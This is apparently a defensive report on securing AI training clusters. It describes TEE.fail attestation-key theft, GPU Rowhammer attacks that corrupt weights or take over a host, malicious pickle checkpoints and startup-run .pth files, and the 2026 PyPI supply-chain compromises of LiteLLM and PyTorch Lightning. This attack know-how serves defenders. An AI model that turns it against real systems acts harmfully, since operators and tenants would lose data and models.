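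Data has to reach an accelerator through a part of the server that the operator controls, so the virtual machine encrypts the data before sending it and the accelerator decrypts it on arrival. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to block access to its memory from the rest of the server before it decrypts anything, and to restore access only after it has encrypted the results.

Links between accelerators also need protection in large training runs, because the all-reduce step constantly sends gradients from chip to chip. The SL5 Standard calls for hardware encryption on all such links inside a Weight Enclave, including NVLink. But SecurityWeek reports that high-speed links in data centres, such as NVLink and InfiniBand, are often unencrypted and poorly monitored.

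The performance cost depends largely on how much data crosses the encrypted links, because the arithmetic inside the chip uses unencrypted data. If a job spends a fraction f of its time on transfers, and encryption makes each transfer take k times as long, the job takes

1 + f(k − 1)

times as long as before, assuming that transfers and calculations do not overlap. Take a hypothetical model that answers questions on one accelerator and spends 2% of its time on transfers. Even if encryption tripled the transfer time, the job would take only 4% longer. A training run that spends 25% of its time exchanging gradients would take 10% longer if encryption made the exchanges just 1.4 times as slow. A benchmark on one accelerator can therefore badly underestimate the cost of training on a whole cluster, and developers should test their own jobs across the links they will use.

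Current accelerators also depend on the processor beside them. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the processor's TEE for memory isolation and code verification, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection can expose the accelerator. The researchers point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and does not need to trust the processor. Such hardware features take years to develop, so the researchers urge AI developers to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed.

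### TEE.fail and physical attacks

This dependence on the processor mattered in an attack made public in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker watch the data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

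The data passing through was encrypted deterministically, so the same data at the same memory address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot decrypt the data can still see when a value recurs, and that was enough to steal the key that signs Intel's attestation reports.

A signature of this kind uses a secret number k, which must be different each time. The processor works through k a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it uses an entry from a lookup table. The researchers compiled a dictionary of the ciphertexts that the table's entries produce, then watched which ones appeared during a signature and so recovered k. For a message with hash h, the signature is a pair of numbers (r, s) that satisfies

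s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

The researchers needed only one signature to recover the signing key of a machine that had the latest updates and Intel's fully trusted status. With that key, they could sign false reports for any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another machine as their own, which let them run AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's checks. They didn't need to break into the accelerator's own memory, which is packaged next to the chip and has no slot for an interposer. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, despite a newer feature that hides ciphertext from the operator's software.

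The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system's kernel. Intel's servers spread their memory over many channels and the interposer can monitor only one, so the researchers modified the kernel to send the right data through that channel. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) also notes the need for kernel control and reports that the attack takes three minutes. Another tenant would rarely have both kinds of access, but the operator does, and one of its technicians might.

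WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks slightly earlier than TEE.fail, also used interposers but worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors. Makers of AI accelerators also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

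Confidential computing is therefore useful against a remote intruder or an administrator who never enters the building. It is much weaker against an operator willing to open the server, although not having to trust the operator is one of the main reasons tenants want it. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only processors known to be in physically secure places. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere would then be useless, but the tenant would again have to rely on locks, escorts and whoever runs the building. Confidential computing still has some value there, because only the few people who can reach the rack could read the weights, rather than everyone with an administrator's password.

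### Rowhammer attacks on accelerators

A tenant can also attack memory without physical access to the server. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the charge in neighboring rows, and if this happens often enough before the chip refreshes them, a bit can change from 0 to 1 or the reverse. An ordinary program can carry out this attack, known as Rowhammer, using only memory it is allowed to read.

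Rowhammer was long a problem of ordinary processor memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show it on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They ran their test for 30 hours on each of four memory banks and found only eight bit flips. One well-placed flip was enough to ruin an image-recognition model, because the model stored each weight as a 16-bit number of the form

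±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f),

where e is a five-bit exponent and f is a fraction between 0 and 1. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. In the worst case the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. Flips in the fraction did almost nothing.

These figures are the worst of up to 50 attempts per model, although eight attempts were usually enough. The experiment also required the attacker and victim to take turns on the same card, and software that immediately gave the victim the memory the attacker had just released. A drop in accuracy to almost zero is also easy to notice. A subtler change could do more harm, but GPUHammer did not test one.

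Stronger attacks followed within about a year. The table shows each attack's main result and how many bit flips per gigabyte it produced on the same card model with error correction off.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image models |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Gained control of the host server |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Gained control of the host server, even with a standard hardware safeguard on |
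| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Gained control of the host server |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Gained control of the host server with error correction on |

*GPUBreach* (2026) targets page tables, which determine the memory each program may use. By corrupting its own entries, a program can reach other programs' memory. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the researchers then used bugs in Nvidia's driver to take over the whole server. According to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, they could also leak a language model's weights, and they cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0% by changing one instruction in a shared mathematics library. This change is harder to spot than a change to a model's weights, and it affects any model that uses that copy of the library.

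Nvidia's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. The kind used on these cards can correct one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but it may mishandle three. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed AI applications by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced so many bit flips that two or three sometimes fell in the same block. Double flips crashed an A6000 about once an hour. On a cloud server that took around 20 minutes to recover from each crash, this would cut availability by almost 23%. In one block with three flips, the ECC mistakenly changed a correct bit and let the program continue with bad data. After a double flip, the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to use a corrupted page table. An ordinary program could use either the faulty correction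 or the delay to take control of the server, though the delay works only if the safeguard that GPUBreach overcame is off. Preparing the attack took about four days.

The A6000 is the only card on which Lin and colleagues demonstrated the GPUThor takeover with ECC on. The cloud provider that supplied their other three cards did not let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gives the impression that the takeover worked on all four models with ECC on. Nvidia issued a notice on 21 August 2026, and four days later OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing, passed the guidance on to its security contacts. The researchers plan to publish their code on 15 November, so operators who share these cards between tenants should act before then.

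The largest training clusters seem to be safer for now. They mostly use accelerators with stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor produced any bit flips on the HBM cards tested. This is only moderately reassuring, since better technique alone raised the number of flips on the A6000 about 7,000-fold between the two studies. GPUHammer adds that confidential computing, which gives one tenant the whole card, prevents the tampering between tenants that the paper demonstrated. Confidential computing was not designed for this purpose, but this protection may be a good reason to turn it on.

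Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but Lin and colleagues warn that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and that its log of replaced memory rows misses the silent triple flips. Better protection would need stronger error correction or memory that counts how often a program opens each row.

### Wrong results without an attacker

Silent data corruption can harm a model in a similar way without any attacker. ECC won't catch it, because ECC protects data stored in memory, and a defective chip's answer is already wrong before it is stored.

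Google combines checks in software, screening of hardware and redundancy, according to Guo and Tomlinson. One well-known software check suits AI because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose that a chip has calculated C = A × B. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the software picks a random list of zeros and ones, x, and tests whether

C·x = A·(B·x).

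If C is wrong, the test misses the error at most half the time, so ten tests with different random lists would miss it less than once in 1,000 times. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, each test needs about 0.03% as much arithmetic as the original multiplication. Training uses rounded numbers, so the software has to allow small differences between the two sides and will miss errors within that tolerance.

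It can be hard to tell a defect from an attack. A defective chip tends to make mistakes whichever tenant is using it, and the mistakes disappear when the same calculation runs on another machine. Rowhammer errors occur at particular places in memory and while a particular tenant's program is running. But an attacker can make a healthy card look faulty. GPUThor caused so many errors in one memory bank that after 18 hours the card marked itself as eligible for replacement under warranty. Before returning such a card, staff should check who was using it when the errors began, or they would miss the attack. They should also investigate a calculation that fails only for one tenant's job before blaming the hardware.

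### Checking accelerators on delivery

Some hardware arrives with defects or implants already in it. AI hardware comes from suppliers worldwide, and Guo and Tomlinson describe its supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured. They also say that strong demand leaves less time for each new design. According to SecurityWeek, a shortage of GPUs often leads new data centres to choose less suitable processors with weaker isolation.

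Thiergart and colleagues recommend keeping out counterfeits by buying from lists of approved suppliers and manufacturers. Attestation also helps, because a fake chip without a genuine factory key cannot sign a valid report. The operator can run this check on every accelerator as it arrives. The operator should also read the card's record of memory errors and replaced rows, which may show that a supposedly new card has been heavily used. Running long calculations with known answers can help detect silent corruption, and should be part of the same inspection.

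Other tests take longer, so Thiergart and colleagues require them only on a sample. The tester tries to read protected memory from the host, requests an attestation and checks its signature, and tries to install unsigned firmware, which the accelerator should reject. They also call for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

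A sample is good at finding widespread problems and poor at finding rare ones. If a fraction p of the accelerators is bad, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of a delivery of 10,000 accelerators are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker has altered just one accelerator, the chance that the sample includes it is only 3%. Testing must also detect the alteration, and a competent attacker would make sure that an altered chip passed all the usual tests.

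Tampering during manufacture is the hardest problem, because a compromised chip would still have a genuine key and produce valid reports. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor built in at this stage can bypass every other security mechanism, so they also want chip makers to protect their designs and production lines against tampering. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components, but private companies can use it only for work on a government contract. Buying from several manufacturers would limit the damage from any one of them, but few companies make accelerators that can train the largest models.

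## Keeping projects apart on the same machines

Even if a chip is genuine and its firmware is sound, two tenants who have no reason to trust each other may use it at the same time or one after the other. In the Lava Labs ranking that SecurityWeek reported, poor isolation between tenants and unsafe reuse of hardware rank third.

*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, changed its supercomputers so that each user seems to have a private cluster. Approving every program in advance would not work, because almost all of the laboratory's users write code and most are not professional programmers. University systems also get a new class of students every autumn. The team considered making the common software safer but judged this unattainable.

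### Six ways to divide a cluster

Operators often combine several of these methods.

| Method | What tenants still share | What an attacker must break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts under a scheduler | Operating system, machines, network, storage | File permissions or the operating system's kernel | Very little |
| Containers | Kernel and the software that starts containers | Either of these | Little speed; more software to maintain |
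| Virtual machines | Physical processor, memory and hypervisor | The hypervisor | Some speed and memory |
| Partitioned accelerators | The chip, its driver and the server around it | The chip's internal barriers or the driver | Partitions that are idle or the wrong size |
| Whole machines per tenant | Network, storage and management zone | Network or storage controls, or firmware that the next tenant inherits | Idle accelerators on partly used machines |
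| Separate clusters | Often the building, staff and login system | Physical barriers, or an administrator's account that works on both | Duplicate equipment |

On a traditional cluster, the kernel (the core of the operating system) stops one user from reading another's memory and private files. But by default, users can list each other's running programs and queued jobs, including the commands that started them. A command may reveal a project name, a file path or even a password. Prout and colleagues hide this information. Doing so also protected their cluster from a 2020 flaw in the Slurm scheduler before the flaw was announced. Users can log in to a compute node only while they have a job there, so a stolen account gives access to fewer machines.

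These settings barely affect speed, but they all depend on the kernel. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw to become root, the administrator account with full control of a machine, bypasses them all. Guo and colleagues warn that on some clusters, having root on one compute node is equivalent to having it on every system.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives each job its own view of files, programs and the network, and can limit which system calls the job makes. But all containers on a machine share the same kernel. Some clusters use rootless containers, which run with only the user's own permissions, so breaking out of one does not by itself give an attacker root. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an academic cluster that uses them. The cluster also lets users run jobs from the command line without a container,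 which its designers accept because they consider the cluster semi-trusted. They offer virtual machines for work that needs stronger isolation.

Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer of software called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among the virtual ones. An attacker who controls the kernel inside one virtual machine must therefore still break the hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for cloud operators, recommends virtual machines for most computing because they cost less than giving each tenant a physical machine. Each virtual machine should belong to only one tenant, and each tenant on Kubernetes should have a separate control plane, the part that assigns work to machines. The guide still describes putting several tenants on one physical machine as inherently less secure, and advises against it where possible. It gives no figures for how much virtual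 machines slow jobs down, so operators have to measure this with their own jobs.

### Dividing one accelerator

Small jobs leave much of an accelerator idle, so several may share one. Time-slicing lets jobs take turns on the chip. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead divides the chip in hardware and gives each job a fixed share of its processing units and memory. Introl's *Multi-tenant GPU security*, a vendor guide, recommends time-slicing only for development, testing, less sensitive data and tenants who trust each other. The GPUHammer attack, which relied on time-slicing, supports this advice.

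Fixed partitions can waste memory. If an 80 GB accelerator has partitions of 20 GB and 40 GB, a job that needs 22 GB must take a 40 GB partition and leave 18 GB idle. An operator can reduce the waste by giving each research group a partition and letting its members take turns using it. Large training runs need whole accelerators, so partitioning mainly helps with small experiments and running finished models.

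### Whole machines and separate clusters

Lincoln Laboratory now lets only one user's jobs run on a machine at a time. An attacker who gains root on a machine therefore finds no other user's jobs there, and a program that uses too much memory can crash only its owner's work.

If each machine has m accelerators and a user runs n jobs that need one accelerator each, the number left idle is

m × ⌈n/m⌉ − n,

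where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With eight accelerators per machine, ten such jobs take two machines and leave six of the 16 accelerators idle. Giving every job its own machine would leave 70 of 80 idle. A training run on 512 accelerators fills 64 machines exactly and wastes nothing, so the policy is expensive mainly for small experiments. *LLload* (2024), about a monitoring tool for the same cluster, reports that it took some time to make the cluster as efficient as it had been when users shared machines. The staff had to adapt several of their tools.

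Giving each project its own cluster removes most of the remaining links between projects, but it also loses the main economic benefit of sharing. Suppose ten projects each need 100 accelerators 30% of the time, independently of one another. Ten separate clusters would need 1,000 accelerators, while a shared cluster of 600 would have enough for everyone about 99% of the time. The saving is smaller if the projects are all busy at once, for example before a conference deadline. Prout and colleagues add that dividing a system into a few large zones does not scale to thousands of users and project groups, and does not separate the users within a zone.

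Two clusters may also be less separate than they look. If they share administrator accounts or load their operating systems from the same stored image, an intruder can cross from one to the other without using the network between them.

### Storage

A tenant with a whole machine often wants root access to install drivers or change the kernel. Many parallel file systems rely on the machine mounting them to enforce permissions, so giving a tenant root on a machine that mounts one is dangerous. In that case, the operator should give the tenant a separate file system or use one that checks each user's identity itself.

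Ordinary users can also expose files by mistake, because Linux lets the owner of a file open it to everyone with one command. Prout and colleagues changed the kernel so that this command has no effect. Users can share files only through approved project groups, and a "data steward", usually the project leader, decides who may join each group. Support staff have a special tool for making common datasets and AI models available to all users.

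Encrypting a whole file system helps protect data if someone steals a disk, but it does not separate the tenants who share the system. Guo and colleagues recommend separate keys for users or groups where possible, so that even an administrator cannot read the stored files without the key. An administrator with root on the compute node may still read the data while a job is using it. File names and sizes can also reveal sensitive information.

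### Fast networks

An ordinary firewall allows or blocks traffic according to network addresses and port numbers. That works poorly on a research cluster, where jobs can run on any machine and new programs may use almost any port. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) describes a firewall used at Lincoln Laboratory that checks who owns the programs. When one program tries to connect to another, the firewall looks up the user and group at each end. It allows the connection if both programs belong to the same user, or if their owners have chosen to share within a project group. It doesn't require any information about the program itself, so it works with newly written code.

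Direct memory access between machines is harder to control. A program registers part of its memory with the network card and gives its partners the address and a key. A partner's card can then read or write that memory, bypassing the kernel at the other end and its protections. A firewall in the kernel can block the ordinary connection over which programs often exchange the key, but it can't inspect the transfers that follow. A tenant who obtained the key to another's gradients could copy them, or corrupt the training run by altering them.

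The main defence is to configure the network to carry traffic only between machines that belong to the same tenant. This works best when each tenant has whole machines, because network partitions usually separate machines rather than users. The operator has to update the partitions every time a machine is reassigned to another tenant. If an update fails, the new tenant may be able to reach the previous tenant's other machines.

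Encryption would add a second barrier, but it is still rare on these networks. Prout and colleagues note that the usual libraries for exchanging messages between compute nodes neither encrypt data nor check who is at the other end. The draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), which adapts NIST's general controls to supercomputers, says that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet and suggests using private networks with no route to the outside instead. These keep outsiders away but do not stop a malicious tenant who is already connected. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final overlay in May, with 60 controls tailored to such systems.

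### Clearing memory between jobs

When a job ends, its data can stay in memory until something overwrites it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next tenant may be able to read data left on an accelerator, which could include part of the model's weights after a training job. The 2025 draft of the overlay has one sentence on this, which calls for clearing user data from accelerators before reassigning them but specifies no method or test. An operator could test the clearing by writing a recognisable pattern into the memory as one user and then searching for it as another. The test should include jobs that crash, because a crash may skip the clean-up step.

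Overwriting the memory is quick. An accelerator that writes 2 TB per second would need 0.04 seconds to overwrite 80 GB. The other steps take longer. Guo and colleagues suggest resetting the accelerators, rebooting the machine, and checking its firmware and critical files. NVIDIA's guide adds erasing the local drives. If all this takes c minutes after a job of L minutes, the machine spends

c / (L + c)

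of its time on cleaning. With ten minutes of cleaning, that is a third of the time for 20-minute jobs but only 0.7% for jobs that last a day. Assigning machines to users helps here too, because the operator can save the full cleaning for when a machine passes to someone else.

### Side channels between tenants

One tenant can learn another's secrets without reading its memory. Suppose an attacker's program and a victim's program share a processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker fills the cache with their own data, waits for the victim's program to run, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim used. If the victim's program uses different parts depending on the bits of an encryption key, the attacker can gradually work out the key. As with radio leaks, a channel can leak a key even if it is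 far too slow for stealing a model's weights.

Software can block some side channels, but this can slow the machine down. Prout and colleagues report that the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that leak data through side channels, reduced performance by 15% to 40%. Some organisations chose to run without them. Giving each tenant a whole machine removes the side channels inside it without reducing speed, although traffic on a shared network can still reveal when a tenant is busy.

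Tenants also share power and cooling, and Guo and Tomlinson include malicious power and thermal attacks among the threats from other tenants. For example, a tenant could strain the power supply by switching many accelerators between idle and full load at the same time. Limiting how much power each tenant uses and how fast that use changes would make this harder.

### The three-way trust problem

Isolating tenants from one another does not settle whether they and the operator can trust each other. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and operators, which they take from NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*. Model owners fear that an administrator will copy their weights. Users fear that the operator will read their data, or that the model owner will misuse it. Operators fear that a tenant's job contains malicious code.

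Many training runs involve only two parties, because the tenant owns both the model and the data. All three are involved when, for example, a hospital rents machines to adapt another company's model to its patient records. It may then be less clear who owns the adapted model. In a paper on running trained models, Anthropic distinguishes the same three parties and notes that an organisation that adapts a base model with its own data may count as the model owner.

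Protecting the operator can conflict with protecting tenants. An operator who scans jobs for malicious code may see the tenant's data, but confidential computing hides both the data and any malicious code from the operator. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, recommends confidential containers, each of which runs inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel. This gives the operator a stronger barrier against a hostile job, but the operator cannot look inside the job and has to rely on external signs, such as network traffic and power use.

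Each party also needs to know which protections are its own job. Contracts differ, but a typical division is as follows.

| Layer | Public supercomputer | Rented cloud cluster | Developer's own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, firmware and clearing between tenants | Computing centre | Cloud provider | Infrastructure team |
| Operating system and scheduler | Computing centre | Tenant, or provider in a managed service | Infrastructure team |
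| Accounts and project membership | Centre and project leaders | Tenant | Security team and project leaders |
| Training code and added packages | User | Tenant | Research team |
| Backups of data and checkpoints | Usually the user | Tenant | Research and infrastructure teams |

A company that runs several teams' jobs on a rented cluster is both the cloud provider's tenant and the operator for its own teams. The provider separates the company from other customers, but the company has to separate its teams from one another, a duty that is easy to overlook. NVIDIA's guide warns that the barriers between containers inside one virtual machine may be weaker than those between virtual machines.

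### When isolation failed

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, and possibly Spain. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, counts nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres, while SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020) reports at least a dozen supercomputers. The attackers used stolen credentials for SSH, the usual tool for remote login, which SiliconANGLE traces to university networks in China and Poland.

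The purpose of the attacks is less clear. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reports that a European response team published evidence from two incidents and thought the attackers wanted to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. In one case the mining ran only at night to avoid detection. But the computing centres gave no technical details, so mining may not explain every break-in. The article also mentions a claim that the attackers had root access in at least one case.

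HotHardware's *Supercomputers Across The EU Are Being Targeted By Hackers To Mine Cryptocurrency* reports that the ARCHER supercomputer in Edinburgh was shut down and all its SSH passwords were reset. Prout and colleagues say the breaches seriously affected COVID-19 research. Separating users helps only partly in such a case, because a thief with a valid credential can use everything its owner can. The NIST draft calls for multifactor authentication at the entrance to the cluster, so a stolen SSH credential alone would not be enough to get in.

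Two more recent failures were in the software that connects containers to accelerators. The cloud security company Wiz found flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit in 2024 and 2025 that each let a container take over its host machine. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the second. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper accepted settings from the container image, so a malicious image could make it load the attacker's code. The attacker would then have root access to the host and could steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on that machine.

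The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. The number of machines at risk depended on how operators had set up their clusters. A machine with only one tenant would have no other customers' jobs to attack. On shared machines, placing jobs at random would give little protection. If a scheduler spreads jobs at random over 100 servers, an attacker who submits 300 short jobs has a 95% chance of running at least one on the server a particular victim is using.

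Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. Operators could install a new version or switch off the faulty feature. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the public record of the flaw, includes a US government assessment from 18 July, one day after Wiz published the details, that listed no known exploitation. Because it was made so early, the assessment is weak evidence about whether attackers used the flaw later.

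Wiz also says that it had already used similar flaws to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that host AI services. These were researchers' demonstrations, but they suggest that containers had also failed to separate customers on live services. Wiz concludes that operators should add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines, rather than rely on containers alone. Wiz sells cloud security products, but the 59 days between its report and Nvidia's bulletin support this advice, because a second barrier can protect tenants from an unfixed flaw. It also helps after a fix comes out, because an operator may have to choose between interrupting a training run and leaving a known flaw open. The NIST draft notes that some jobs run longer than the time an organisation allows for installing patches.

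## Software tools and the code they bring in

Barriers between tenants don't help when a tenant's own job brings in malicious code. Most of the software in a training job comes in packages that other people wrote, and these depend on other packages that the researcher may never have heard of. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with one of these packages, and the victims then install it themselves.

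### From a public registry to the accelerators

A hypothetical small library reports progress during training. Its maintainer publishes it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python, the main programming language of AI research. A researcher installs it on a laptop and adds it to the project's list of required packages. A build system downloads everything on the list, tests the project and packs the project and its packages into a container image. The scheduler then starts this image on every machine assigned to the job. If one file in the library has been altered, a run with 512 accelerators, eight to a machine, would execute it on 64 machines.

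| Step | Who can change the code | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The maintainers, or anyone who steals their login or publishing token | Code on the machine of everyone who installs the new version |
| Laptop | The researcher, or any package already installed there | The researcher's keys to the cloud, the cluster and the code repository |
| Build system | Anyone who can edit its instructions or the outside tools it uses | Publishing keys, and a way to alter the finished image while the source code stays clean |
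| Image store | Anyone who may upload images | Code in every later job that uses the image |
| Cluster | Anyone who can submit or alter a job | The weights, data and checkpoints the job can read, and a chance to corrupt the training |

Installing a package can be enough to run its code, even if no program ever uses it. Each time Python starts, it checks its library folder for .pth files and runs any line in them that begins with "import". A malicious package can leave such a file there so that its code runs whenever anyone starts Python in that environment.

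On the cluster, training libraries such as PyTorch and DeepSpeed run in the same process as the model. A malicious version could therefore read the weights directly from memory. Confidential computing would not stop it, because the malicious code would already be inside the protected environment.

### Notebooks, trackers and job orchestrators

Some tools, such as notebooks, give attackers a way in without a malicious package. A notebook is a web page where a researcher types code and sees its results. The code runs on a server, often a compute node with access to the project's data, so anyone who obtains the server's login token can run commands as the researcher. Notebooks also make a project's software harder to track, because a researcher can install a package mid-session without adding it to the project's list. Saved notebooks include results as well as code, so a key that someone printed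 while debugging can end up in a shared repository.

Experiment trackers record the settings and measurements from every run, and often store the finished model. A thief who can read a tracker gets a well-organised account of the team's research methods, including failed attempts. Someone who can write to it could replace a stored model with a malicious file.

Job orchestrators start programs on many machines, so they are dangerous if they accept jobs from strangers. Ray, a popular open-source orchestrator for Python, was designed for networks whose users trust one another. For years, its default settings let anyone who could reach its job interface submit code without logging in, and attackers have used Ray clusters exposed to the internet to mine cryptocurrency. Operators have to require a login and keep the interface off public networks, since checking packages does not prevent this kind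 of attack.

### Model files that run code

A model downloaded from a public site can also bring in hostile code. PyTorch has traditionally saved checkpoints in pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. One instruction finds a function by name, and another calls it with values from the file. An ordinary checkpoint uses these instructions to rebuild its tables of weights. A malicious file can instead use them to run an operating system command as soon as someone loads the file.

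Guo and Tomlinson report a significant increase in incidents involving malicious models on platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They explain that data is scarce and training is expensive, so developers depend on other people's models and datasets.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. The file begins with a list of each table's name, number format, shape and position, and the rest is plain numbers. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's own loader has also been stricter, accepting only a short list of harmless functions by default. This restricted mode existed earlier as an option, but a flaw let a specially made file run code despite it. The project disclosed the flaw in April 2025, after version 2.6 had fixed it.

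Neither measure covers everything. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loader runs if the user agrees. The weights may also contain a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model, which no file format can prevent. An operator can still make old pickle files much safer for tenants by loading them in a disposable sandbox without network access or credentials, saving the weights as safetensors and passing on only the new files.

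### From torchtriton to the attacks of 2026

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, experimental versions released every day, needed a package called torchtriton that the project kept in its own registry. Nobody had claimed that name on PyPI, so an attacker was able to upload a malicious package there under the same name. The standard installer, pip, installed the public copy instead of PyTorch's. For about five days, people who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux got the attacker's package, which collected SSH keys and other files and sent them out.

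In 2026, attackers instead took over genuine packages that many people already used. The first major victim was LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use AI models from many companies through a single interface. The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security flaws. According to Akamai, on 19 March a group called TeamPCP used a token it had stolen three weeks earlier to tamper with Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service. The group changed 76 of the add-on's 77 version tags so that projects using them would run the group's code.

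LiteLLM's build system ran the compromised Trivy scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, blame three weaknesses at the company: it had not pinned Trivy to a known version, all stages of the build shared one environment, and this environment contained permanent publishing keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attackers bypassed the official release process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI on 24 March. The malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that it spread to Kubernetes clusters. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. According to Trend Micro, people noticed the attack only because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself and crash a machine.

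One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to 4 TB of data, including source code. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action lawsuit involves over 40,000 people. The article presents the exposure of secret training methods as fact, but Nolan, writing two days earlier, called reports about customers' data and projects unconfirmed.

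On 30 April, attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces the company's advisory, in which the company tells users to replace all exposed credentials and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. The company was still investigating the cause when it last updated the advisory on 12 May. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* says the attackers took over the publisher's account and the malware also published infected versions of packages, so each victim could help spread it.

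Attackers hit LiteLLM again on 21 October. By then it had adopted PyPI's recommended publishing method, so a stolen publishing key would no longer have been enough. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the attackers instead used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They used one account to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it and the third to delete the records.

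On 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. After PyPI blocked the first, they still uploaded the second, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates from the package's usual traffic that people downloaded the malicious versions about 150 times. At the same rate, the full 39 minutes they were online would give about 190 downloads.

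| Attack in 2026 | Time online | Reach | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 downloads | The Mercor breach; a stolen archive linked to 2,488 corporate domains |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI; up to 2 hours 33 minutes as container images | About 23 million downloads a week across all versions | Investigation still open the next day |
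| Microsoft Agent Framework, 17 November | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes | About 150 to 190 downloads | No confirmed theft |

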